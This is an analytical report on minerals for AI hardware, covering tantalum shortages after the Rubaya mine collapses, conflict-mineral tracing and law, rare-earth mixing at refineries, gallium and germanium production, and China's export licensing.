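Tantalum was already becoming harder to get when heavy rain brought down part of the Rubaya mines in January 2026, killing about 200 people. A second collapse in March killed at least 200 more. An analyst at Mysteel, a Chinese market research firm, told Yicai that the collapses had shut the mines completely. In *A Trillion in Computing Power, Stuck on One Tantalum Capacitor*, the Chinese business newspaper *Economic Observer* (2026) dated the shutdown to January and expected it to last six to twelve months. But the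 March death toll suggests that people were still digging or had soon returned.

The *Economic Observer* reported that hundreds of nearly finished servers at one Chinese manufacturer were held up by a lack of a few tantalum capacitors. The article names several managers but not their companies, so their accounts are hard to check. Many of the other widely quoted figures about the shortage have no named source.

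| Figure | Value | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the tantalum price, first half of 2026 | 158% | China Nonferrous Metals Industry Association |
| Price of tantalum ore | $220–235 a pound, against $70–85 for most of the past 15 years | An unnamed industry source |
| Tantalum capacitors in a mainstream AI machine | 2,000–3,000 | *Economic Observer*, without a source |
| Tantalum capacitors in Nvidia's GB200 server | 3,000–5,000, against 30–50 in an ordinary server | An unnamed brokerage |
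| Lead time for capacitors | 40–52 weeks | A manager at an unnamed contract manufacturer |
| Share of an AI server's cost | Usually under 1% | A manager at an unnamed server maker |

The capacitor counts may not all refer to the same unit, since Nvidia also sells the GB200 as a rack with 72 accelerators, which would need many more capacitors than a single server. The capacitors' low share of the cost is easier to believe, because the accelerators are so expensive. As with the dysprosium in ceramic capacitors, the difficulty is getting the part at any price.

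Server makers can't easily stockpile capacitors because they would have to store many types. Capacitors differ in voltage, capacitance and resistance, and even a slightly different part may not work. Unnamed supply-chain contacts told the *Economic Observer* that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had reserved more than 70% of high-end production through long-term contracts. If so, the shortage affected Chinese server makers more than the largest American buyers, and the Chinese companies' accounts are a poor guide to how much it slowed AI construction worldwide.

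### Was AI demand or lost supply to blame?

The price of tantalum metal rose from around 2,600 yuan a kilogram at the end of 2025 to 7,300 at the end of March, then fell to about 6,900 by the end of June. The whole increase came in the three months in which the mines at Rubaya collapsed twice. AI demand grew more steadily, so it doesn't explain such a sudden jump.

The quantities also point to lost supply. Capacitors account for about a third of tantalum use, so losing 15% of world supply equals losing almost half the tantalum used in capacitors. AI servers would have had to add that much demand within a few months to have the same effect. A manager at a Chinese tantalum powder company said AI orders were growing fast but were still a fairly modest share of its business, and that its shipments had not surged.

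Demand still mattered. Kemet, the largest tantalum capacitor maker, made the first of several price increases in June 2025, more than six months before the first collapse. Its April 2026 increase was steepest for the polymer capacitors used in AI servers. Tin and indium, two other electronics metals, also rose in price by 40% and 60% respectively in the first half of 2026, which suggests that some of the pressure affected the whole industry.

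The wait for capacitors is also long because a new production line takes 18 to 24 months to build, and the big manufacturers have been expanding mostly for cars and industrial equipment. More ore would lower the price of tantalum but would not quickly shorten the wait for finished parts. Lost supply was probably the main reason tantalum's price jumped, while AI demand and too few capacitor factories explain more of the delays.

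Global Witness argues in allAfrica's *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (2026) that AI demand could make the mines more lucrative and encourage armed groups to seize others. This is plausible, but a higher coltan price will not automatically raise M23's income. The levy is $4 a kilogram whatever the coltan sells for, unless M23 raises the rate, and the collapses reduced the quantity it could tax. The estimate of $800,000 a month predates both the price rise and the collapses, so it is a poor guide to what M23 earns now.

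### Tin from Wa State and Bisie

Tin also comes from areas held by armed groups, but more countries mine it, including Indonesia, China and Peru. AI servers need it mainly for solder, which typically contains more than 95% tin. The United Wa State Army, the largest armed group leasing land to rare earth miners in Shan State, also controls Myanmar's most important tin mines, around Man Maw. Smelters in China process the ore.

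The Wa authorities, who controlled the mines, chose to halt mining in August 2023, officially to conserve the remaining ore. Fighting with Myanmar's military did not force the halt, as the two sides have had a ceasefire since 1989. The Wa authorities began to allow mining again in 2025, but production was slow to recover.

Alphamin suspended work at Bisie, its large industrial tin mine in Congo's Walikale territory, on March 13, 2025, as M23 rebels advanced. It resumed in mid-April, when M23 withdrew. M23 never held the mine, so its advance threatened the tin supply but did not let the group profit from the mine's ore. The threat continued after the withdrawal. Later in 2025, the UN Group of Experts found that M23 and Rwandan troops were trying to capture Walikale town.

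M23 profits from tin by taxing or smuggling ore from Rubaya and South Kivu. In early 2025, its fighters also looted more than 500 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ores from exporters' warehouses in Goma and Bukavu. Congo's cobalt, used in some batteries, comes mostly from the country's southeast, far from M23's front.

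## Can buyers find out where their minerals came from?

A company that designs AI chips buys finished parts, not ore. A trader, an exporter, a smelter, a capacitor maker and a board assembler may all stand between it and a coltan mine, and each usually knows only the firms it deals with directly. To learn where its tantalum came from, the company has to ask its suppliers, who must ask theirs, and so on down the chain, and it has to rely on their answers.

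### How due diligence works

Due diligence means checking whether mineral purchases fund armed groups or abuses. Most large electronics companies follow the OECD's guidance, which has five steps. AMD's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026), a yearly filing by the American chip company, follows them in order. A company sets up a policy and a team to run it, identifies the risks in its supply chain, acts on them, supports independent audits at chosen points in the chain, and publishes the results. Under the guidance, a buyer should immediately suspend or end purchases from a supplier that may be funding a rebel group. For lesser problems, such as bribery, the buyer can keep buying while pressing the supplier to improve.

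Under the ITSCI scheme in central Africa, a government agent at the mine weighs each bag of ore, seals it with a numbered tag and records the number, weight and mine in a logbook. The bag gets a second tag at the trading house. The smelter can then compare the tags with the records.

The audits take place at smelters because ore from many mines comes together there. Intel's *Conflict Minerals Report* explains that nobody can determine the ore's origin with any certainty after smelting. Smelters are also few enough to visit. Intel's suppliers named 215 smelters and refiners for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (3TG), while eastern Congo alone has thousands of small mines.

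The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) runs the main audit program. A smelter passes if the auditors are reasonably confident that its checks on its suppliers meet the OECD's guidance. The auditors judge the smelter's procedures, so it can pass even if it has bought ore with false papers.

### What the law requires

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, applies to companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. A company must first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the metals came from Congo or a bordering country. If it has reason to think they did, and that they were not all scrap, it must investigate further and publish a conflict minerals report. According to Kavanagh, in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, companies must report buying from an armed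 group but face no penalty for having done so.

The SEC no longer enforces all of these requirements. A federal appeals court struck down a requirement to describe certain products as not found to be "DRC conflict free", ruling that it violated companies' freedom of speech. In April 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the further investigation and the report. Companies must still make the first inquiry, and the rules have not changed notably since then, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. Most companies still attach a full report. Law firm Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* attributes this to habit and to confusion about what the staff statement allows.

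Since January 2021, EU Regulation 2017/821 has required companies that import more than a set yearly amount of 3TG ore or metal into the European Union to follow the OECD's steps. National authorities check their records. The regulation covers conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world, but not metal inside finished products, so a European company that imports AI servers has no duties under it for the tantalum they contain.

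| Material | Section 1502 (US) | Regulation 2017/821 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Tantalum from eastern Congo | Covered, including in finished products | Covered as ore or metal only |
| Tin from Wa State, Myanmar | Not covered, because Myanmar does not border Congo | Covered as ore or metal only |
| Rare earths from Kachin | Not covered | Not covered |
| Gallium and germanium | Not covered | Not covered |

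The US secretary of state can add minerals to Section 1502 only if they finance conflict in Congo or a neighboring country, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Financing the war in Myanmar would not qualify Kachin's rare earths, so covering them would take a new law.

### What AMD's filing can establish

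AMD competes with Nvidia in AI accelerators, and all its products may contain 3TG. It owns no factories, so for its report on 2025 it used the industry's standard questionnaire to ask its manufacturing suppliers which smelters their metal came from. The suppliers named 219 smelters and refiners, about 95% of which had passed an RMI audit or signed up for one. AMD also found a few that did not meet its standards and had its suppliers remove them by early 2026.

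The filing is much vaguer about origin. AMD knows that 16 of the 219 smelters buy from Congo or its neighbors. That count comes from RMI data, which cover only smelters that have passed an audit and group countries together, so AMD can't tell which country a smelter's ore came from. Its list of possible origins has nearly 90 countries and territories, including Luxembourg and Hong Kong, which are presumably sources of scrap.

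The filing also doesn't show which smelters' metal is in AMD's chips, because some suppliers listed every smelter their whole company uses. The list includes all four tantalum smelters that Global Witness suspects of using conflict coltan, but the filing doesn't show whether they used it.

Other chip companies' figures differ partly because they measure something different. NVIDIA's *Specialized Disclosure Report* (2025) covers one year earlier than the other two reports.

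| | AMD, 2025 | Intel, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelters and refiners named | 219 | 215 | 246 |
| Of these, linked to Congo or its neighbors | 16 | 31 | 39 |

AMD and Intel named almost the same number of smelters for the same year, but AMD linked 16 to the region and Intel linked nearly twice as many. AMD counted only smelters "known to source" there. Intel also counted those it had reason to believe may have done so, and it used its own survey as well as RMI's data. AMD's figure is therefore better read as a minimum.

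Nvidia got answers from all of its relevant suppliers but still could not determine the origin of all its 3TG. It does not deal directly with smelters, and it warns that the information it receives may be wrong or fraudulent. For 2025, Apple said it found "no reasonable basis for concluding" that its smelters had financed armed groups in the region, as quoted by 9to5Mac. A company could truthfully say this even if its auditors had missed smuggling, because the statement describes only the evidence the company had.

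GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. An estimated 62% of the companies that investigated further could not determine where their minerals came from, even though companies have had a decade of practice. The figure was 67% for 2015, when about 97% also could not tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, according to GAO (2016). In 2022 it was 53%, according to Kavanagh. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so these figures don't show a clear trend.

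### When the tag names the wrong country

A tag on a bag of ore is only as reliable as the person who attached it. If an agent or trader seals Congolese coltan with a Rwandan tag, as smugglers of ore from Rubaya described to Global Witness, the ore will pass every later check. The smelter has a valid tag number, the auditor finds complete records, and the chip company receives the name of an audited smelter. In July 2025, UN experts wrote that smuggling from eastern Congo into Rwanda had reached "unprecedented levels", according to Swissinfo's *Critical Minerals Driving Renewable Energy Growth*.

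A false Rwandan label on Congolese ore misleads a company trying to find out whether an armed group profited, because the papers point to a peaceful Rwandan mine. The label doesn't help the company avoid Section 1502, which also requires further investigation of Rwandan ore because Rwanda borders Congo.

The accusations against ITSCI predate M23's capture of Rubaya. In *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), Global Witness estimated that up to 90% of the ore tagged around Nzibira, in South Kivu, in early 2021 had not come from mines inspectors had approved. ITSCI rejected the report's conclusions. RMI removed ITSCI from its list of recognized schemes later that year. In a press release on allAfrica, Global Witness now argues that the Better Mining tracing program and RMI's own audits have also let conflict coltan through. It also objects that the industry helps to design, finance and run these checks.

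The incident reports and suspensions that ITSCI cites in its defense show that it finds some problems, but not how many it misses. The traders' accounts suggest that it misses a lot. ITSCI has a stronger case if the alternative is no scheme at all. Its tags depend on government agents, and no tagging scheme can do much where officials help the smugglers. But without tags, many buyers would refuse all ore from the region, including ore from mines that no armed group controls.

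A laboratory can sometimes check the origin stated on a tag by testing the ore. Coltan from different deposits differs in age and trace elements, and Germany's geological survey has built a reference collection of samples. The laboratory has to test the ore before smelting, which removes most of these differences. The test also works poorly once an exporter has mixed ores from several mines.

### When the refinery mixes the ore

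No fraud is necessary to hide the origin of rare earths, because refineries mix concentrates from different countries before separating the elements.

Suppose a refinery blends 40 tonnes of rare earth oxides from Kachin with 60 tonnes from elsewhere, and a customer buys 10 tonnes of the product. If the refinery mixed the feeds thoroughly and both contained the same elements in the same proportions, the amount from Kachin in the purchase is

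10 × 40 / (40 + 60) = 4 tonnes

In practice, the proportion of dysprosium differs between feeds. Suppose the Kachin feed is 4% dysprosium and the other feed is 1%. Kachin then supplies 1.6 tonnes of dysprosium and the other mines supply 0.6 tonnes, so Kachin's share is 1.6 / 2.2, or about 73%. A customer who buys only dysprosium therefore depends much more on Kachin than the refinery does overall, at 40%.

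| What the buyer of 10 tonnes might claim | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| "Our material contains nothing from Kachin" | No |
| "About 4 of our 10 tonnes came from Kachin" | Yes, if the two feeds had the same composition |
| "The refinery bought enough feed elsewhere to cover our order" | Yes, if it makes this promise for no more than 60 tonnes in total |
| "None of our money went to mines in Kachin" | Nobody can show this |

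The third claim relies on a bookkeeping method called mass balance, which sellers of palm oil and cocoa also use. The claim can be honest, but it may change nothing at the mine. Six careful customers could each claim 10 tonnes of non-Kachin feed, while the refinery assigns the Kachin material to customers who don't ask about origin and keeps buying the same 40 tonnes of it.

A refinery could process the two feeds separately, but its hundreds of tanks always contain metal from earlier batches, so the first product after each switch would still be a mixture. If the refinery won't disclose how it mixed the feeds, the buyer can't tell whether none, some or all of the 10 tonnes came from Kachin.

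Real buyers usually don't know figures like the 40 and the 60 either. Ryan Castilloux, the founder of Adamas Intelligence, told Fishbein and Naw that tracing heavy rare earths from mine to market is virtually impossible. He argues that anyone who buys from China is contributing to what happens in Myanmar, because so much of the world's supply comes from there. This is only probable for a single small purchase, but it is nearly certain for a company that buys regularly from several Chinese refineries.

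Refineries would be as good a place to check the origin of rare earths as smelters are for tantalum. There are few of them, nearly all in China, and their operators know who sold them the concentrate. Since October 2024, Chinese regulations have required rare earth companies to record the movement of their products in a traceability system, but that system serves the Chinese authorities. Foreign customers have no comparable audit program, and they have hardly begun to ask where their rare earths come from. For 2025, Nvidia planned voluntary surveys of cobalt, mica, copper, graphite, lithium and nickel, but not rare earths.

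### Did the US law help or harm Congo?

Congress hoped that less money from minerals would weaken the armed groups. Several economists have concluded that Section 1502 made matters worse, at least at first. Parker and Vadheim (2017) used records of where violence occurred to compare parts of eastern Congo before and after the law. In a passage the House Financial Services Committee (2026) quotes, they report that the law increased looting of civilians and moved militia battles toward gold-mining areas. Their explanation is that a militia living off a steady tax on tin miners has a reason to protect them. When buyers stopped taking the tin, some militias turned to robbery and others to gold, which is easy to smuggle.

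In *More Legislation, More Violence?*, Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) extended the data to 2015. They estimated that the law had raised the incidence of battles by 44%, looting by 51% and riots by 28% in a territory with an average number of gold mines. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) compared births near the affected tin, tantalum and tungsten mines with births elsewhere. They estimated that the law had increased the probability of infant death in nearby villages by at least 143%, and they found signs that mothers could afford less health care.

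The timing makes all these estimates hard to interpret. Congress passed the law in July 2010. In September, Congo's president banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces for six months, and in April 2011 the electronics industry's smelter program stopped accepting untagged ore. Comparing mining areas with other areas removes the effect of events that hit the whole country equally, but not the effect of a mining ban. So some of the harm the studies attribute to Section 1502 probably came from the ban. But the law may have helped prompt the ban, and fear of the law was certainly one reason buyers left.

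GAO covered a longer period, using monthly data on violence in eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022. It found no evidence that the SEC's rule had reduced violence, and the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. GAO compared the neighboring countries with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other poor countries whose violence had followed a similar path before the rule. After the rule, violence in the neighboring countries was no different from that in the synthetic control. The SEC objected to some of the methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

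Defenders of the law point to changes at the mines. UN experts reported in 2010 that armed groups or army units controlled almost every mineral deposit in the Kivu provinces. By 2016, surveys by the Belgian research institute IPIS found that 79% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten miners they covered worked at sites with no reported interference by armed groups. The two findings are only loosely comparable, because the first is a general judgment and the second covers only mines that researchers could reach. *House Vote to Defund Conflict Mineral Transparency Could Imperil Endangered Wildlife* (2017), a statement by WCS, a conservation group that works in Congo, also reported positive changes but gave no data.

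Both sides can be right, because armed groups may have left many tin and tantalum mines and then fought over gold, which would improve the first set of figures and worsen the second. M23's capture of Rubaya shows that the gains at the mines could be reversed. GAO also heard in interviews that the rule led companies to track their minerals better, but this benefit does little for people in Congo unless it also cuts off the armed groups' income.

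Opponents in Congress now cite this research in a campaign to end the law. In June 2026, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee asked President Trump to terminate, revise or waive it. They argue that the law drives American companies out of central Africa, to China's advantage, and that compliance has cost $709 million and six million staff hours. That estimate dates from 2015 and is less than a tenth of the $9.4 billion to $16 billion that the National Association of Manufacturers predicted in 2011 as the initial cost. The association still cites its forecast.

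A repeal bill passed the committee by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026. wtfvote.us' *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to repeal certain disclosure* (2026) listed no vote by the full House as of mid-June.

The president can waive the rule for up to two years by declaring that a waiver serves national security. To end the rule, he would have to certify that armed groups no longer take part in and benefit from the trade, which would be hard to defend while M23 holds Rubaya. A waiver might change less than either side expects, since most companies have kept publishing full reports in the nine years since SEC staff stopped insisting on them.

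## Where do gallium and germanium come from?

Gallium and germanium are by-products, so how much reaches the market depends on whether the plants that process the host ore extract them. Most plants don't, and the metal ends up in waste heaps or as a trace impurity in another product.

### Gallium from alumina refineries

An alumina refinery turns bauxite into alumina (aluminum oxide), which smelters turn into aluminum. In the usual method, the Bayer process, the refinery mixes crushed bauxite with hot caustic soda. The aluminum dissolves, while the iron oxides and most other impurities stay solid and are removed as red mud. When the solution cools, aluminum hydroxide crystallizes, and the refinery reuses the solution on the next batch.

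Gallium is directly below aluminum in the periodic table and dissolves along with it. Most of it stays in the liquor when the aluminum crystallizes, so it builds up from one batch to the next. Suppose each batch adds an amount a of gallium to every liter, and a fraction f of the gallium in the liquor leaves with the alumina. The concentration C stops rising when the two balance:

a = f × C, so C = a / f

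If each batch adds 6 milligrams of gallium per liter of liquor and 3% of the dissolved gallium leaves each time, the concentration settles at 200 milligrams per liter, which is typical. Refineries can extract gallium only because it builds up to this level, more than 30 times what a single batch contributes.

To recover gallium, a refinery pumps some of its Bayer liquor through columns of resin beads that bind gallium much more strongly than aluminum. It washes the gallium off the beads into a smaller volume of liquid, then uses an electric current to deposit the metal. The refinery reuses the liquor to make alumina, so alumina output hardly changes. According to Project Blue's *China tightens control on gallium processing technology from Bayer liquor*, the gallium produced this way is 99.99% pure or slightly less, and Chinese companies held more than 60% of the world market for the resins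 in 2023.

Some of the gallium that leaves with the alumina ends up in the dust of aluminum smelters. The European Union asked several producers to look into recovering it from the dust, but Norway's Hydro replied that its Brazilian alumina contained too little gallium, according to AlCircle's *China restricts gallium and germanium exports, Europe explores boosting domestic production*.

### Germanium from zinc residues and coal ash

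A zinc smelter typically roasts its ore concentrate, dissolves it in sulfuric acid and uses an electric current to plate out the zinc. Even a trace of germanium in the acid spoils this last step, because hydrogen forms in place of zinc and some of the deposited zinc dissolves again. So smelters must remove germanium whether or not they can sell it. Most leave it in a residue with iron and other impurities. Smelters that want the germanium treat the residue further to make a richer concentrate.

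Some lignites (soft brown coals) also contain germanium, which groundwater carried into the plant matter before it became coal. When a power plant or furnace burns the lignite, the germanium evaporates, then condenses on the fine ash that filters catch. Fastmarkets' *Are China’s export curbs on gallium and germanium a political symbol* names coal ash as China's source, although Chinese zinc smelters recover germanium too.

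Both routes then use the same chemistry. The refinery treats the concentrate or ash with strong hydrochloric acid:

GeO₂ + 4 HCl → GeCl₄ + 2 H₂O

The product, germanium tetrachloride, boils at about 84°C, so the refinery can distill it away from most other metals. Fiber makers buy the purified tetrachloride directly, so the germanium in a data center's optical cables may never have been a metal. For other customers, the refinery adds water to turn the tetrachloride into germanium dioxide, then heats the dioxide in hydrogen to get metal.

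### Purifying the metals for chips

Gallium that is 99.99% pure contains 100 parts per million of other elements. Chip and laser makers often want 99.99999% purity, which leaves 0.1 parts per million of other elements, because stray atoms change how a semiconductor conducts.

Refiners can remove many impurities by melting the metal and freezing it slowly, since the growing crystal leaves most foreign atoms in the liquid. The segregation coefficient k measures this effect:

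k = impurity concentration in the solid / impurity concentration in the liquid

If the first metal to freeze contains a tenth of the original impurity concentration, three rounds could at best reduce the concentration a thousandfold, which is the gap between the two grades of gallium. Gallium melts at about 30°C, so the work needs little heat. Germanium melts at 938°C, and refiners usually move a heater slowly along a bar of it, creating a narrow molten zone that carries the impurities to one end. They cut that end off and melt it again.

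High-purity gallium comes from more countries than the crude metal does. In the previous year's USGS data sheet on gallium, Dair (2025) names Canada, China, Japan, Slovakia and the United States as the main producers, with a combined output of about 320 tonnes in 2024. World capacity was 340 tonnes a year, plus another 280 tonnes a year for recovering gallium from scrap. The scrap comes from making gallium arsenide wafers and devices, and none of it comes from discarded electronics in the United States.

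A country can therefore appear to be a gallium supplier without producing any from ore. Canada and Germany together provided 44% of US gallium imports in 2021–24, according to Schnebele, though neither made primary gallium in those years. Their plants depend on scrap and crude gallium from elsewhere, most likely China. A new purification plant in another country would not help much if China stopped selling the crude metal.

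### Production by country

Schnebele's figures for primary, low-purity gallium are the latest from USGS. The 2025 output figures are estimates.

| Country | Output in 2024 (tonnes) | Output in 2025 (tonnes) | Capacity in 2025 (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 839 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Russia | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Japan | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Other countries | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| World (rounded) | 848 | 900 | 1,700 |

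China's unused capacity, about 700 tonnes, is almost as large as its output. The 100 tonnes listed for other countries is mostly idle equipment in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine. That capacity is five times what the United States uses in a year (19 tonnes), but some of these plants have not produced gallium for a decade, so the figure is a poor guide to what they could make now.

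No comparable table exists for germanium. Tolcin names only six countries known to process or recycle it commercially (the United States, Belgium, Canada, China, Germany and Russia) and gives no tonnages. Semafor's *Belgium backs major germanium plant in DR Congo* puts China's share at about 60%. Even allowing for the poor data, this is much smaller than China's share of gallium.

### How China came to make 99% of primary gallium

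China's position in gallium arose entirely at the processing stage, since bauxite is common and, as Akimitsu points out, gallium has no deposits of its own. China built an aluminum industry that now makes 60% of the world's aluminum, and with it many refineries whose liquor contained gallium. CSIS's *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* attributes the metals industry's growth to government subsidies and tax incentives.

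The size of China's aluminum industry alone can't explain its 99% share of gallium, because its share of aluminum is only 60%. Published rules lend little support to the common explanation that Beijing requires every alumina refinery to extract gallium. That claim comes from an unnamed specialty metals expert who spoke to Fastmarkets, a price-reporting firm. The conditions that China's industry ministry issued for the aluminum industry in 2013 cover plant size, energy use and the recovery of alumina, but do not mention gallium. The ministry describes the 2020 version as non-mandatory guidance, and its main text doesn't mention gallium either. A requirement could still exist in local rules or in the approvals for individual plants.

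There is better evidence that the Chinese government regarded the metal as useful. Its mineral plan for 2016–2020 listed gallium and germanium among the "advantageous" minerals that China had in surplus, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025). But the list came after most of the foreign closures, so it can't have caused those.

Low prices probably drove several countries out of primary gallium production. *A gallium lens on China's minerals dominance and how to break it* says Western companies stopped recovering gallium after China flooded the market at the start of the 2010s. The dates fit that explanation, since Kazakhstan ceased primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Ukraine most likely stopped in 2022, but Dair attributes that to the war with Russia.

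Producers outside China still struggle to compete on price. The Greek company Metlen plans to make 50 tonnes of gallium a year from 2027, which it says would meet all of Europe's demand. Miningmx's *Europe risks missing out on gallium boom* (2026) reported that Metlen's chairman complained that European buyers would not pay more than the Chinese price. Metlen has gallium to sell, so the complaint is partly a sales pitch. But costs in the United States are also more than 20% higher than in China, according to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*. The economist Ian Lange, quoted in the same article, warned that the market is so small that it would crash from oversupply if too many new plants opened.

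### Why a higher price brings little extra metal

Suppose a zinc smelter earns 1% of its revenue from germanium and the rest from zinc. The table sets its original revenue at 100 and keeps the quantities of both metals the same.

| | Zinc revenue | Germanium revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Germanium price doubles | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Germanium price triples and zinc price falls 10% | 89.1 | 3 | 92.1 |

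When the germanium price doubles, the revenue from a tonne of zinc ore rises by only 1%, about as much as it would if the zinc price rose by 1%. If the smelter responded by processing 1% more ore, its germanium output would also rise by 1%. The same price rise would double the revenue of a mine that sold only germanium, giving it a strong reason to expand.

The last row resembles the situation at the Tennessee zinc mine, which stayed shut while germanium tripled in price. Germanium would have to become almost 11 times as expensive to make up for a 10% fall in the price of zinc.

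Germanium's share of revenue somewhat understates the incentive, because a smelter spends most of its income on ore. If its profit is 5% of revenue, a doubled germanium price raises that profit by a fifth. This might keep a struggling smelter open, but it doesn't produce more zinc ore, which comes from mines that are often paid little or nothing for the germanium in it.

Gallium is worth little to an alumina refinery. A tonne of average bauxite contains 50 grams of gallium, worth $21 at the October 2024 Chinese price of $420 a kilogram. A refinery that recovered a tenth of it would earn about $2, while the alumina from the same tonne sells for well over $100.

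### Plants that throw the metal away

The argument above applies to plants that already recover the metal and can get more only by processing more ore, but many plants recover none. According to a USGS estimate that AlCircle cites, only 3% of the germanium in the world's zinc concentrates reaches the market. Raising that share to 6% would double the supply from this source without new mines. Much of the germanium that doesn't reach the market is probably too dilute to be worth extracting. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* nevertheless describes potential recovery capacity in the G7 countries as significant compared with demand for the two metals.

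Whether it is worthwhile for a plant to recover the germanium it discards depends heavily on the price. Suppose new equipment could recover 5 tonnes a year at a cost of $10 million a year, including repayment of the investment. The plant would break even at $2,000 a kilogram. It would lose $3 million a year at the average 2023 price of $1,392 and make more than $10 million at the 2025 price of $4,100. But the investment makes sense only if the owner expects high prices to last for years. An investor in gallium must also consider the 700 tonnes of idle capacity in China, which could bring the price down at any time.

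Chinese gallium shows how large this kind of response can be. The price of low-purity gallium in China rose 75% between June 2023 and October 2024, and output rose from 621 tonnes in 2023 to 839 in 2024. The output figures come from different data providers, so the increase of about a third is approximate. Some of the expansion was under way regardless of the price. A Chinese producer quoted in Fastmarkets' *Escalating oversupply in China’s gallium market* expected at least 12 tonnes of new monthly capacity in 2024, because many alumina companies already had the basis for making gallium. This fits poorly with the idea that the government had long required all alumina companies to extract gallium.

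Germanium-rich lignite is another exception. Some Chinese deposits contain several hundred grams of germanium a tonne. At 300 grams, the germanium in a tonne of coal would be worth about $1,200 as finished metal at the 2025 price, many times the coal's value as fuel. A company can mine such coal mainly for the germanium, and it then behaves much more like an ordinary producer.

### The slag heap at Lubumbashi

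Congo's germanium comes from Big Hill, a heap of old smelter waste in the southeastern city of Lubumbashi. The heap contains about 10 million tonnes of slag, which holds germanium, zinc, silver, cobalt and copper, according to Argus, a price-reporting firm. The operator is Société du Terril de Lubumbashi (STL), a subsidiary of the state mining company Gécamines. STL dissolves the metals from the slag in a plant that opened in October 2023, and it exported its first germanium concentrate a year later.

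The buyer is Umicore, a Belgian refining and recycling company that signed a partnership with STL and Gécamines in May 2024. Umicore provides technical help and turns the concentrate into material for fiber optics, solar cells and electronics. In July 2026 Belgium approved a state guarantee that would let Umicore pay for deliveries in advance, although the terms were still under negotiation. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), an article from a Kinshasa newspaper, presents the partnership as a success for local processing and technology transfer. So far, local processing stops at the concentrate, which is then purified in Belgium.

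The plant's output has been far below early promises. Ecofin Agency's *DR Congo* (2024) reported that it could meet up to 30% of world demand. Semafor puts its capacity at about 30 tonnes a year, or up to 15% of demand, and estimates that it produced four to five tonnes in 2025. If 30 tonnes is 15% of world demand, total demand is about 200 tonnes, and the plant supplied 2% to 2.5% of it.

### Do these metals come from a conflict zone?

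Lubumbashi is close to the Zambian border, roughly 1,100 kilometers south of Rubaya in a straight line. M23 does not hold the slag heap or tax the concentrate. A state company owns the slag, which is already above ground, and sells to a known buyer under contract, which leaves few opportunities for the smuggling that hides the origin of coltan. A careful buyer might still treat the area as high-risk under the OECD's guidance. Congo's government is also fighting M23, so income from Gécamines could indirectly help fund its side of the war. But if that made this germanium a conflict mineral, the term would apply to every export that earns money for a state at war.

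The same question arises with Russia, which processes an unknown share of the world's germanium and makes about 6 tonnes of gallium a year, less than 1% of the world total. In Ukraine, the war probably ended gallium production rather than being funded by it.

China's refineries use a lot of imported bauxite, much of it from Guinea, where soldiers seized power in 2021 but no rebel group controls the bauxite mines. Almost no gallium comes from a conflict zone. Describing germanium as coming from one is misleading, because the Congolese supply is small and comes from a city far from the fighting.

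## What do China's export controls restrict, and which are in force?

China restricts mineral exports mainly by requiring licenses for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and it bans few sales outright. It has suspended two further sets of restrictions until January 2027. One banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the other includes rules on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. Licensing remains in force, so an American company can import gallium or dysprosium from China only if the exporter has a license.

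### How an export license works

The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, sets the current procedure. The Chinese exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), but the foreign buyer has to supply much of the paperwork. An application includes the contract, a technical description or test report, and documents certifying who will use the goods and for what. MOFCOM can also ask for end-user documents from the government of the buyer's country. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without MOFCOM's permission. After the sale, the exporter has to report on shipping, arrival, installation and use.

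A single-item license covers one export to one end user and lasts up to a year. An exporter with an internal compliance system and regular customers can apply for a general license, which allows repeated shipments for up to three years. Under a general license, a factory that needs magnets every month doesn't have to wait for approval of each order.

MOFCOM has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on an application it has accepted. This excludes time spent consulting experts or inspecting the exporter or end user, and there is no limit if the case goes to the State Council (China's cabinet) or the Central Military Commission. *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, from Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, warns exporters that MOFCOM often exceeds its published times.

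If a foreign buyer doesn't cooperate with checks, MOFCOM can put it on a watchlist. The 45-day limit then no longer applies, and the exporter must submit a risk assessment with each application. Exporters may not sell the relevant items to companies on a separate, harsher control list without special approval.

Each export license application identifies a foreign user of the metal to the Chinese government and describes how the metal will be used. Electronics companies, by contrast, often can't find out which mine their metals came from.

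### Gallium, germanium and the US ban

In July 2023 MOFCOM and China's customs administration announced that eight gallium products and six germanium products would need export licenses from August 1, whatever their destination. The list includes gallium and germanium metal, gallium nitride and gallium arsenide wafers, and the germanium tetrachloride that optical fiber makers use. It does not include finished transistors, lasers or optical fiber. The rule therefore affects foreign companies that make components from these materials, but a server maker that buys finished parts from China needs no license under this rule.

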